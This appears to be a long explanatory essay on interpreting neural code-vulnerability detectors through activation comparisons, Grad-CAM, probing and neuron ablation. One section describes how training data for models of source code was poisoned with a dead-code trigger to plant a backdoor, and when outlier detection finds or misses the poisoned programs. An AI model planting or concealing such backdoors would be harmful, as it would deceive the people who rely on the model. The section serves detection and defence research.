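Neurons in two networks can be compared by running both networks on the same inputs and pairing neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Ainsworth and colleagues used such matching to merge models. Their algorithm gives every neuron a partner, even if no neuron in the other network closely corresponds to it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for close counterparts among five language models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) in the medium-sized model and 4.16 per cent of neurons in the small one.

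Those models learned from general text, but matching also failed in a test on code. *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* describes small networks trained on different samples of Java methods. The neurons with the highest correlations matched because their values were nearly all zero in every network. No other neurons had a significant match.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is safer because fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights and has no step that swaps one neuron with another. Neuron 17's role can still drift, though. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five small models through training and found that over 80 per cent of the neurons with counterparts in other models still had them at a later checkpoint, rising to over 90 per cent in the last two layers. This evidence is indirect because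 the models were continuing their original training, and a neuron could keep a counterpart while both changed. A more direct check is to run the model on the same set of programs before and after fine-tuning and correlate neuron 17's activations.

### From recorded activations to a ranking

The analyst first chooses a layer and decides what to count as a neuron. Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every token separately. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, define a neuron as one hidden unit of this network. The standard design has four hidden units for each number in a token's vector. CodeBERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so it has 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 across its twelve layers. Other researchers compare the numbers in the token vectors themselves, as the fine-tuning experiments above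 did at the middle layer. Trying every layer and reporting the best one increases the chance of getting an impressive result by luck, so it is better to choose the layer in advance or using separate programs.

The software then runs the model and records each neuron's activation at every token. The first `save_name` has 22 C tokens and the patched version has 36, so a neuron's two lists of activations have different lengths. There are two ways to deal with this.

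Aligning the two programs allows their activations to be compared token by token. The first fourteen tokens of the two versions match one for one, the fourteen tokens of the check have no counterpart, and `strcpy` at position 15 matches `strcpy` at position 29. In most generative models, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so the first fourteen differences must be zero, and `strcpy` is the first shared token where the check can have an effect. In CodeBERT, vectors also depend on later tokens, so every position can change. Alignment doesn't work for programs with little in common, so it can't be used for most comparisons between groups.

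Pooling reduces each neuron's activations to one number per program, such as the average, the maximum, or the value at the marker token that the classifier uses. The average depends on program length. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.96 at `strcpy` and zero at every other token in both versions of the function. Its average is 3.96/22 = 0.18 in the first version and 3.96/36 = 0.11 in the second. The difference of 0.07 comes entirely from the extra tokens. The maximum is the same in both versions, but maxima also tend to rise with length because longer programs have more tokens that could produce a high value.

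Al Atiiq and colleagues report that vulnerable functions averaged about 25,000 to 220,000 active units, depending on the layer of Gemma-2-2b, while safe functions averaged 5,000 to 15,000. A token's vector in that model has only 2,304 numbers, so the counts presumably add up many tokens. If so, longer functions would get higher counts regardless of their content, and a fair comparison would have to match the two groups for length.

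After subtracting, the analyst has to put the neurons on a common scale. Raw activations don't have one. If a neuron uses ReLU, doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The network behaves exactly as before, but the neuron's raw difference is twice as large. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which holds for any positive factor. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this dependence. For two groups of equal size, the standardised difference, also known as Cohen's *d*, is

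$$d_n = \frac{M_n}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{n,V}^2 + s_{n,S}^2\right)}}$$

where $s_{n,V}$ and $s_{n,S}$ are the neuron's standard deviations within the groups. For a single pair of programs, the analyst can divide $\Delta_n$ by the neuron's standard deviation over a large collection of other programs. Neurons that hardly ever vary need care, because dividing by a number close to zero can make a trivial change look enormous.

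A large standardised difference doesn't mean that the neuron affects the prediction. To rank neurons by their influence, the analyst multiplies each difference by the neuron's output weight or, if there are more layers to come, by the gradient of the class score:

$$e_n = \Delta_n \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_n}$$

Gradients give only an estimate of this, because they are local and the difference between two programs may be large. Grad-CAM sums similar products to score positions, whereas here each neuron keeps its own product. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) use a related score to find neurons that specialise in one programming language. They multiply the absolute activation by the absolute gradient of the model's prediction error and average the product over programs in that language. Because the values are absolute, the score shows how strongly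 a neuron affects the error but not in which direction.

### An example with four neurons

A hypothetical detector's last layer has four neurons, and the score for "vulnerable" is the weighted sum of their activations. The standard deviations come from a large set of other programs.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, vulnerable function | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
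| Activation, patched function | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Raw difference | **0.7** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standardised difference | 0.5 | 0 | **2.0** | −1.0 |
| Output weight | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Effect on the score | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | **−0.3** |

Neuron 1 has the largest raw difference, 0.7, but its activation varies so much between programs that a change of this size is unremarkable. Its output weight is zero, so it cannot affect the score. Neuron 3 has the largest standardised difference. Its change of only 0.2 is twice its usual variation, so it is the best candidate for a neuron that represents something about the patch, but it adds just 0.02 to the difference in scores.

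Neuron 4 has the largest effect on the score, but in the wrong direction. Its activation is lower on the vulnerable function, which lowers that function's score by 0.3 relative to the patched one. The vulnerable function scores 1.50 in total and the patched function scores 1.78, so this detector wrongly rates the patched function as more dangerous. Someone who looked only at neuron 3 might conclude that the detector had found the defect.

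The sign also matters for ranking. Al Atiiq and colleagues select the 20 neurons with the highest positive mean differences. This ranking would put neuron 4 last, although it is the main reason for the wrong answer. Neuron 2 has the same value on both functions, so it drops out of all three rankings, yet it adds 0.1 to both scores. Activation differences don't show what two programs have in common, even when that largely determines the verdict.

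### Selectivity across several groups

Mean differences suit two groups. With more groups, such as programming languages or types of bug, researchers can ask whether a neuron is active mainly for one of them. Tang and colleagues devised a measure for human languages, called language activation probability entropy. For each neuron $n$ and group $g$, let $p_{n,g}$ be the share of tokens at which the activation is above zero. Dividing by the total over all groups gives proportions $q_{n,g}$ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

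$$H_n = -\sum_g q_{n,g} \log_2 q_{n,g}, \qquad q_{n,g} = \frac{p_{n,g}}{\sum_{g'} p_{n,g'}}$$

Low entropy means high selectivity. For example, a neuron might be active on 60 per cent of the tokens in functions with buffer overflows and on 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the tokens in functions with three other bug types. Scaled to sum to 1, these rates become 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and their entropy is about 1.19 bits. The entropy would be 2 bits if the neuron were equally active in all four groups, and 0 if it were active in only one.

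The measure depends only on whether an activation is above zero, so scaling up a neuron's activations does not change it. But a neuron that is almost always off, active on 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 per cent of tokens, also gets 1.19 bits. Tang and colleagues therefore require a high activation probability in at least one language, as well as an entropy among the lowest 1 per cent of neurons. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the method to eleven programming languages and warn that it depends heavily on these thresholds.

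Comparing neuron activations also works less well on code than on human languages. Kargaran and colleagues had trouble isolating neurons for C# and Java, which closely resemble several other languages. Yin and colleagues point out that many programming languages share constructs such as `for` loops. When they switched off the neurons that the entropy measure had linked to Java, the model did slightly better at writing Java. Types of bug may be even harder to separate, since functions with different bugs can share a language, a project and most of their vocabulary.

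Saletta and Ferretti (2023), in *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain*, also use entropy, but to measure how widely a single neuron's activations spread over a range of values, without dividing the programs into groups. This measure is easy to confuse with selectivity. An entropy near zero on this measure usually indicates that the neuron almost never activates.

### False positives

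Studies that compare activations between groups normally run a significance test on each neuron. At the 5 per cent level, a neuron with no real difference still has a one in twenty chance of being flagged. CodeBERT has 36,864 neurons, so about 36,864 × 0.05 = 1,843 would be flagged even if none responded to vulnerabilities. If a study flagged 2,200, perhaps 350 more than expected by chance, the list would not show which neurons reflected a real difference.

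The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a neuron needs a *p*-value below 0.05/36,864, or about 0.0000014. This makes even one false hit unlikely, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ where

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{36{,}864} \times 0.05$$

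The procedure then accepts the first $k$ neurons. This is meant to keep the expected share of false hits at or below 5 per cent, so a list of 400 neurons should contain about 20 at most. Activations in the same layer often rise and fall together, which complicates the guarantee. Shuffling the "vulnerable" and "safe" labels many times and repeating the whole analysis each time accounts for these correlations, because it shows how large the biggest difference gets when the labels carry no information.

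The sample size in these tests is the number of programs, not the number of tokens, because tokens from the same function are not independent observations. Functions from the same project may not be independent either, since they often share names and coding style.

Ranking neurons without a test doesn't avoid the problem. Al Atiiq and colleagues used both corrections on 26 tests of overall activation size, one for each layer, but their list of neurons is just the top 20. They then looked for a visible boundary between vulnerable and safe functions in a heat map of those neurons. If the map shows the same functions they used to select the neurons, the selection itself will produce some contrast. Even if none of the 36,864 neurons truly differed between the groups, the top 20 would have standardised differences of roughly 0.3 or more with 236 functions in each group. That contrast is faint,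 so a sharp boundary would be hard to attribute to chance alone, but measuring how much of it is real requires functions that weren't used in the selection.

Saletta and Ferretti treated single neurons as classifiers. For each neuron, they tried a series of thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy. On a balanced sample, a threshold that puts every program in one class is 50 per cent accurate, and the best of many thresholds will usually score higher. They therefore ran the same search with random labels to measure the accuracy expected by chance.

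Testing on held-out programs also shows whether a difference carries over to unfamiliar code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) evaluates probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. On the kinds of code they were trained on, the probes separated vulnerable from fixed functions with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On 234 real vulnerabilities of unseen types, they scored the vulnerable function above its own fix in 61 to 67 per cent of cases, where chance is 50 per cent. Unfamiliar bugs may not account for the whole drop, because telling a function from its own fix is a different and probably harder task.

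### Control pairs

A difference in activation can be real but irrelevant, and neither statistical correction nor testing on new programs will remove it. If patched functions are usually longer, a neuron that responds to length will separate patched from vulnerable functions in every sample, and more data will only make the result more statistically significant. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the patched version was longer in 87.5 per cent of their C and C++ pairs, so a rule that called the shorter function vulnerable would beat every probe they trained.

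Cichoń and Dmitruk then tested their probes on 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5 per cent. The probes ranked the vulnerable function higher in a median of 78 per cent of these pairs, against 64 per cent for a baseline that used only word frequencies, so length doesn't explain the whole result. But on 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, the probes' median fell to 55 per cent, close to chance. The probes had mostly learned to detect code that patches add. Cichoń and Dmitruk had also kept each project's functions together, so that no project appeared in both training and testing. Neither this precaution nor matching the lengths would have exposed the problem without the other checks.

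For a single function, an analyst can write the controls by hand:

| Pair | What differs | Is either version safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Original `save_name`, and the same with `int n = 0; int m = 0; n = m;` before the copy | Fourteen harmless tokens | No |
| Original `save_name`, and the same with `buf` renamed `tmp` | One name | No |
| Patched `save_name`, and the same with the check moved below `strcpy` | The order of two lines | Only the patched one |

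The harmless statements contain exactly as many tokens as the length check they replace. If a neuron's activation changes by 0.7 between the original and the patched function, and by 0.6 when the harmless statements are added instead, most of its response is not specific to the check. Renaming the buffer is the equivalent control for neurons that respond to names.

Moving the check after the copy tests the defect more directly. Both versions have 36 tokens and use the same words, but in the second the check runs too late to prevent the overflow. A neuron whose activation differs between them can't be responding to length or to the mere presence of an `if`. It could still be responding to the position of `strcpy`, which moves from token 29 to token 15, so this pair needs its own control that moves a harmless line from before the copy to after it.

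## The case that the two methods show what a model has learned

Supporters of the two methods point out that both derive their scores from numbers the model itself computes for a program. Neither relies on a second, simpler model that imitates the first, or on a language model's own account of its answer. The scores also take little computation, so an analyst can explain every function that a detector flags.

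Supporters add that a model's accuracy does not always show what it has learned. Suppose most of the vulnerable functions in a test set are long. A detector that recognises unchecked copies and another that only measures length could both be right 80 per cent of the time. Explanations might distinguish them if the first detector's high saliency scores fall on calls such as `strcpy` and the second's are spread over the whole function.

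The evidence for this view ranges from ratings by online workers to experiments in which researchers planted a cause and then looked for it. It supports claims that certain code affected the score or that a model represents a certain property, but it gives very little support to claims about how a model reasons.

### User studies and a biased image classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies of Grad-CAM with photographs and paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers saw Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a much finer picture from another gradient method, guided backpropagation. The main comparison was with other workers' ratings of guided backpropagation alone, so the difference measures what Grad-CAM added.

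The first study tested whether people could tell which class a picture explained. Forty-three workers saw explanations of photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, and had to name the object each explanation was for. The study covered 90 combinations of photograph and object and four explanation methods, with nine ratings for each picture. Workers chose correctly 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to a third method, deconvolution, raised accuracy from 53.33 to 61.23 per cent. If the workers had only two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so even the best result was modest.

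In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from two image classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not tell from the predictions which network was better. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where a positive score meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could therefore identify the better network from the explanations alone, although they showed most of that preference with guided backpropagation, which does not use Grad-CAM.

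Neither study establishes any of the three claims about a model. A method that only outlined the named object would do well in the first study, regardless of how the network recognised it. In the second, workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its pictures looked more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions even if it doesn't reflect how the model works.

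A third experiment did measure the effect on the score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting changes in the class score with the maps. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the guided version, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for CAM. Both versions of Grad-CAM did better than the other two methods, but a correlation of 0.254 means the map's ranking accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the patches' ranks.

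Supporters probably find the doctor and nurse classifier from the same paper most persuasive. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on the top 250 results of an image search for each profession. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the classes the same size, then retrained the network, which reached 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

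The errors and the retraining support the same conclusion as the map, that faces and hair affected the score, so the evidence is stronger than a map alone would be. An analyst could have found the bias without a map by sorting the errors by gender, but would have had to think of gender first. A map can suggest a cause that nobody had considered. For a vulnerability detector, maps might repeatedly highlight one project's logging function.

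### Turning functions into pictures

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) brought this kind of explanation to code in *VulCNN* by turning functions into images that a convolutional network could classify. They wanted a detector that used program structure, as graph networks do, but ran much faster, and they report that VulCNN is about six times faster than *Devign*.

The conversion first removes comments and replaces names the programmer chose with neutral ones such as `VAR1` and `FUN1`, but keeps the names of library functions such as `strncat`. The analysis tool Joern then builds a program dependency graph, in which each node is a line of code and the edges show how data and control pass between lines. Another tool, sent2vec, turns each line into a vector of 128 numbers.

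The next step uses centrality, which in the study of social networks measures how well connected a person is. A line's degree centrality is the number of edges at that line divided by the number of other lines in the graph. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function with eight lines in its graph, so the divisor is seven.

| Line after renaming | Edges | Degree centrality |
|---|---|---|
| `char * VAR1;` | 1 | 0.14 |
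| `char VAR2[100];` | 3 | 0.43 |
| `VAR1 = VAR2;` | 4 | 0.57 |
| `VAR1 = FUN2(VAR1);` | 5 | 0.71 |
| `char VAR3[50] = "";` | 4 | 0.57 |
| `strncat(VAR3, VAR1, strlen(VAR1));` | 4 | 0.57 |
| `VAR3[50-1] = '\0';` | 3 | 0.43 |
| `FUN3(VAR1);` | 2 | 0.29 |

The picture has three channels, like the red, green and blue channels of a photograph. The first contains each line's vector multiplied by the line's degree centrality. The second uses Katz centrality, which also counts indirect connections, and the third uses closeness centrality, which is high for lines only a few steps from the others. Each channel has 128 by 100 numbers, with room for 100 lines of code.

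The dangerous line in this example is the call to `strncat`, which limits the copy to the length of the source instead of the space left in the destination. It has a degree centrality of 0.57, the same as the harmless assignment `VAR1 = VAR2` and lower than the call to `FUN2`. Well-connected lines therefore have larger numbers in the picture whether or not they are dangerous, which could also make them brighter on a saliency map.

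The network has 320 filters, 32 of each size from one to ten. It passes the largest value from each filter to a final layer that decides between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". Wu and colleagues call their explanation method a class activation map (CAM). Plain CAM doesn't work on a network that keeps only the largest values, but Grad-CAM++, the method Cheng and colleagues name, does.

The picture keeps each line of code separate, so scores along it convert directly to line scores, and an analyst doesn't have to add up token scores. But if the filter sizes are measured in lines, the largest filters cover ten lines at once, so a peak at one line may be due to a neighbouring line.

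Keeping only the largest values causes a subtler problem. Suppose one filter produces 3.0 at the `strncat` line and 2.9 at the call to `FUN2`. The network uses only the 3.0, so lowering the 2.9 to zero would not change the class score. But Grad-CAM++, like Grad-CAM, gives the whole feature map a single weight, so both lines come out almost equally bright.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the heat maps help security analysts understand why the network labelled a function as vulnerable, and that a redder line is more likely to be vulnerable code. The first claim, about the model, could hold where the second, about the program, fails. For example, if the network correctly flagged a function because of a harmless line that often appears near overflows, an accurate map would explain the label but highlight harmless code.

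A heat map might be most useful as a guide to the model when the model raises a false alarm. Wu and colleagues evaluated VulCNN on 13,687 vulnerable and 26,970 non-vulnerable functions. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of ethical hacking tools, gives VulCNN's accuracy as 82 per cent and its true positive rate, the share of vulnerable functions it catches, as 94 per cent. If the test functions had the same mix as the whole collection, these figures imply that VulCNN also flagged about 24 per cent of the safe functions, and that about a third of all its flags were false. A rescaled heat map has a reddest line even when nothing is wrong with the function, so it would mislead an analyst who used it to find a bug, but it could show what caused the false alarm.

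Wu and colleagues also used VulCNN to scan more than 25 million lines of code and found 73 vulnerabilities missing from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue. Vendors had quietly fixed 17 of these, four had disappeared from the code, and 52 were still in the products. This is good evidence that the detector works and a reason to find out what it learned, but its heat maps could still point to the wrong lines.

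The network may have learned partly from the layout of the pictures. *VulMCI* (2024), a later system that used VulCNN's published code, reports that pictures with stronger continuity between their rows improve detection. It creates extra training pictures by joining code from different nodes of a function's control-flow graph. If the arrangement of rows affects detection, a bright row may partly reflect which lines sit next to it.

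VulCNN's heat maps are therefore only approximate evidence that the marked lines affected the score. They do not show that the network represents "an unchecked copy" as a property, or that it identified why the copy was dangerous.

### Code properties in single neurons

Neuron studies can address the claim about representation more directly, because they test whether activations separate many programs or tokens that differ in a known way. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, examined seven models, including CodeBERT and two small generative models for Java and Python. Two of the seven, BERT and RoBERTa, were originally trained only on English text. The four tasks were naming token types, detecting defects, recognising pieces of code that do the same thing (clone detection) and matching code to a search query.

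For the last three tasks, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned each model, then recorded the vectors at all its layers and trained a separate linear probe on them. A neuron here means one number in such a vector, so each model has 9,984 neurons, with 768 in the initial token vector and 768 in each of twelve layers. To find the smallest useful set, they dropped whole layers, removed neurons that were strongly correlated with others, and ranked the rest by the size of their weights in the probe.

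The probe performed about as well with a small fraction of the neurons as with all of them. For CodeBERT, its accuracy on defect detection was 64.02 per cent with all 9,984 neurons and 64.24 per cent with 79. On clone detection, its F1 score was 0.805 with all the neurons and 0.799 with nine. Sharma and colleagues conclude that over 95 per cent of the neurons are redundant for the tasks they studied.

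"Redundant" here means that the probe can do without those neurons, though the model may still need them. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so switching off thousands of neurons inside CodeBERT could change the values of the 79 that the probe uses. The probe's training also affects the figures. With RoBERTa, it detected defects with 48.39 per cent accuracy using all the neurons and 56.96 per cent using nine of them. The full set can't hold less information than those nine, so the lower accuracy must come from how the probe was fitted.

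Sharma and colleagues also found several different sets of neurons that predicted about equally well, so a short list of important neurons may not be the one the model uses. The researchers also suggest that a small set may work because the task allows shortcuts. Accuracy of 64 per cent on a two-class task could easily come from cues such as length.

Sharma and colleagues' most careful experiment was on token types. A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with each token, without using anything the model has computed. To measure this, they gave each distinct token a random label and trained the probe again. It still reached 77 per cent accuracy on CodeBERT, against 99 per cent with the real labels. They then removed tokens that always have the same label, such as `=` and brackets, which left six types: identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, types and numbers. Accuracy fell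 to 15 per cent with random labels, roughly what guessing would give, but only to 86 per cent with real ones, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

In these data, the neuron with the most recognisable role is neuron 519 in layer 5 of the Python model, whose five strongest responses are to the numbers 79, 104, 78, 118 and 99. Other neurons respond to more than one kind of token. Neuron 47 in CodeBERT's layer 0 takes positive values for numbers and negative ones for identifiers, while neuron 717 in layer 7 responds mainly to strings but also to a bracket.

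These results are good evidence that the models represent token types. They are weaker evidence of what training on code contributed, because a probe on BERT, which was trained on English, reached almost 84 per cent with 116 neurons. In GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, the initial token vectors alone gave 88.53 per cent, slightly more than all the layers together. A model can recognise a number from the token itself, without using context, but it can only detect a missing length check from how several lines relate to each other.

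Sharma and colleagues suggest that neuron analysis could link methods that mark important parts of the input to studies of a model's internal representations. On `save_name`, for example, a Grad-CAM map might highlight the 24 in `char buf[24]`. An analyst could look for neurons that respond to the 24 and check whether they respond to every number or only to buffer sizes. This could rule out some mistaken readings of the map, though it would not prove that the model compares sizes.

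Saletta and Ferretti looked for more abstract properties in an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, not to classify anything. The input was a vector of 300 numbers for each Java method, and the narrow layer had 30 neurons. After training the network on more than 400,000 methods, they tested the 330 neurons in the narrow layer and the two layers after it as classifiers.

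The input vectors came from either doc2vec, which treats code as ordinary text, or ast2vec, which uses the program's syntax tree as well as its names. The table gives the accuracy of the best single neuron for each property.

| Property of the Java method | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 | 81% | 84% |
| Name contains "test" | 63% | 71% |
| Name contains "daemon" | 70% | 68% |
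| Takes an array and returns an array | 64% | 65% |
| Returns an array | 59% | 64% |
| Random labels | 54% | 52% |

Cyclomatic complexity measures how much a program branches. It starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each `if`, loop or similar construct, so the first version of `save_name` has a complexity of 1 and the patched version has 2. The best neuron separated simple from complex methods far better than would be expected with random labels, and Saletta and Ferretti conclude that some neurons detect real properties of code.

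With ast2vec input vectors, 39 of the 330 neurons classified complexity with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but with doc2vec only one did, so some of the information was probably already in the input vectors. Testing each of the 300 input numbers as a classifier in the same way would show how much the autoencoder had added. Complex methods also tend to be longer, so a neuron that tracks length could appear to detect complexity.

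With those reservations, this study also supports the claim that a network represents a property. It can't show that the neurons affect a prediction, because the autoencoder never predicted complexity and has no class score for them to influence.

### Switching off one language's neurons

Kargaran and colleagues tested whether the neurons they selected affected the output. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, open generative models from Meta, on 50,000 files in each of eleven programming languages and 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. They chose about 400 neurons for each language using Tang and colleagues' selectivity measure. They then set those neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

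When Kargaran and colleagues switched off one programming language's neurons in Llama 3.1, predictions in that language generally got worse, while predictions in other languages barely changed. For most languages, this difference grew as they switched off more neurons. It stayed small for C# and Java, and they conclude that isolating neurons specific to these two languages isn't feasible. C++ and HTML showed a somewhat similar pattern.

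The researchers suggest that the neurons selected for C# and Java are shared more widely with other languages, and they cite a separate experiment on 581 pieces of code, each written in seven languages. For every pair of languages, they measured how often the model's internal vector for a piece of code was closer to the vector for its translation than to the vector for any other piece. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the other C-like languages close behind.

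The method also worked poorly on CodeLlama. Switching off a programming language's neurons had little effect, and beyond 12,500 neurons it sometimes harmed other languages more than the chosen one. English was the only language with clearly separate neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's long additional training on code led its programming languages to share neurons, though they have not tested this on other models.

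The failures support the method in one respect, because they show that switching neurons off can rule out a list that looks convincing. Selecting by activation always produces a list of neurons, and the lists for Java and Ruby look equally convincing. Where the test succeeded, it supports the claim that the neurons both respond to a particular language and affect the model's predictions in that language.

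This evidence doesn't show what the selected neurons do. Most of them were in the lowest layers, but those that belonged to a single language were mainly in the top three, where the model turns its internal state into output tokens. A neuron there might only make Ruby's `end` more likely than a closing brace, a real and specific effect that would reveal nothing about how the model understands a Ruby program.

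### Looking for a planted cause

In all these studies, the researchers had to guess which properties a model had learned. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) knew one such property because they had planted it. They trained models to predict a method's name from its body and added poisoned examples to the training data. Each poisoned example contained a trigger, a piece of code that never runs, such as `if random() < 0: print("fail")`, and was labelled "create entry" whatever the method did. This training gives the model a backdoor, which means that it behaves normally until the trigger appears and then predicts the attacker's label.

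When 1 per cent of the Java training data contained the backdoor trigger, one model gave the planted answer for 99.9 per cent of test methods with the trigger. Its F1 score on clean methods was 37.3, slightly above the 36.4 of an unpoisoned model. Supporters of explanation have cases like this in mind, where a model has learned something it shouldn't have but its accuracy looks fine.

To find the poisoned examples, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared each program's internal vector with the average. If $R(x)$ is the vector for program $x$, $\hat{R}$ is the average over the training set, and the rows of $V$ are the ten directions in which the vectors vary most, the outlier score is

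$$s(x) = \left\lVert (R(x) - \hat{R})\,V^{\top} \right\rVert$$

This is an activation difference measured along ten combinations of neurons instead of one neuron at a time. With only two combinations, a program that differed from the average by 3 along one and 4 along the other would score 5. The scores can be calculated without knowing which programs carry the trigger, but the method requires an estimate of how many do. The last step discards 1.5 times that number of programs, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the model on the rest.

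This test is stronger than the others because the researchers planted the cause. They know the right answer, so they can count how many poisoned programs the method finds instead of judging whether its findings seem sensible. They also know that the model relies on the trigger, because adding it to clean programs changes the output. They chose the programs to poison at random, so poisoned and clean programs don't differ in project, author or subject, as vulnerable and safe functions usually do. The trigger makes a program slightly longer, but so would any inserted code. Retraining without the suspected programs also shows whether the behaviour disappears.

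The results for Java depended heavily on the choice of internal vector. The sequence model reads a program token by token, and its encoder output summarizes the whole program. The path model, code2seq, reads many paths through the syntax tree, and its encoder output is a plain average of the path vectors. Context vectors are the weighted mixtures a model uses to produce each word of its answer. A varied trigger is a piece of dead code that differs in each program.

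| Model and internal vector | Trigger | Poisoned share | Backdoor success | Poisoned programs found | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, encoder output | Fixed | 1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Sequence model, encoder output | Varied | 1% | 97.2% | 3.9% | 97.6% |
| Sequence model, encoder output | Varied | 5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Path model, encoder output | Fixed | 5% | 97.4% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
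| Path model, context vectors | Fixed | 5% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 2.2% |
| Path model, context vectors | Varied | 5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 31.6% |

At its best, the method found nearly every poisoned program, and retraining eliminated the backdoor. The same calculation failed to separate poisoned programs from clean ones when applied to simple word counts or to the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the network. The separation therefore depends on what the network computed about the programs, which is strong evidence that the network had learned to represent the trigger.

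At its worst, using the path model's averaged encoder output, the method caught only 17.6 per cent of the poisoned programs. Discarding 7.5 per cent of the training data at random would catch about 7.5 per cent. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi explain that this model relies mainly on attention over the separate paths, so averaging them loses the information it relies on. Someone who examined only that average could have declared the model clean while the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

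The Python experiments produced the opposite mismatch, in which the sequence model clearly represented the trigger but seldom gave the planted answer. One backdoor was meant to put the word "new" in front of the correct method name. With 5 per cent poisoning it succeeded only 18.3 per cent of the time, yet the model's encoder output identified 99.9 per cent of the poisoned programs.

Natural spurious cues are probably harder to find than these triggers. A trigger is a distinct piece of code that always comes with the same label change, whereas a cue such as length varies gradually and goes with the label only some of the time. Even with planted triggers, the method missed nearly all the poisoned Java programs when the trigger was both varied and rare, although it found 99.8 per cent of the equivalent Python ones when it used the sequence model's encoder output.

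## The case that they do not show how a model reasons

Critics accept that both methods use numbers from inside the model, but object that averaging, ranking or singling out units can lose information about how the model used those numbers. Small worked examples can demonstrate some of these errors, and several of the errors have at least a partial remedy.

### Averaging can reverse a ranking

Suppose a detector has one feature map, with an activation of 1 at the `strcpy` line and 2 at a length check. Its output layer has a separate weight for each position, 3 for the `strcpy` line and −1 for the length check. The "vulnerable" score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, and the gradient of the score with respect to each activation equals the weight at that position.

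| | `strcpy` line | Length check |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 |

This detector correctly treats the copy as evidence of danger and the check as evidence of safety. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and multiplies both activations by 1, so the check appears twice as bright as the copy. An analyst would conclude that the detector had mistaken the check for the fault.

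Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this problem to the averaging step. Because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, it can keep the map's pattern of high and low values or turn it upside down, but it can't adjust individual positions. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding across feature maps:

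$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{k,i}} A_{k,i}\right)$$

In the example, this gives 3 for the copy and 0 for the check.

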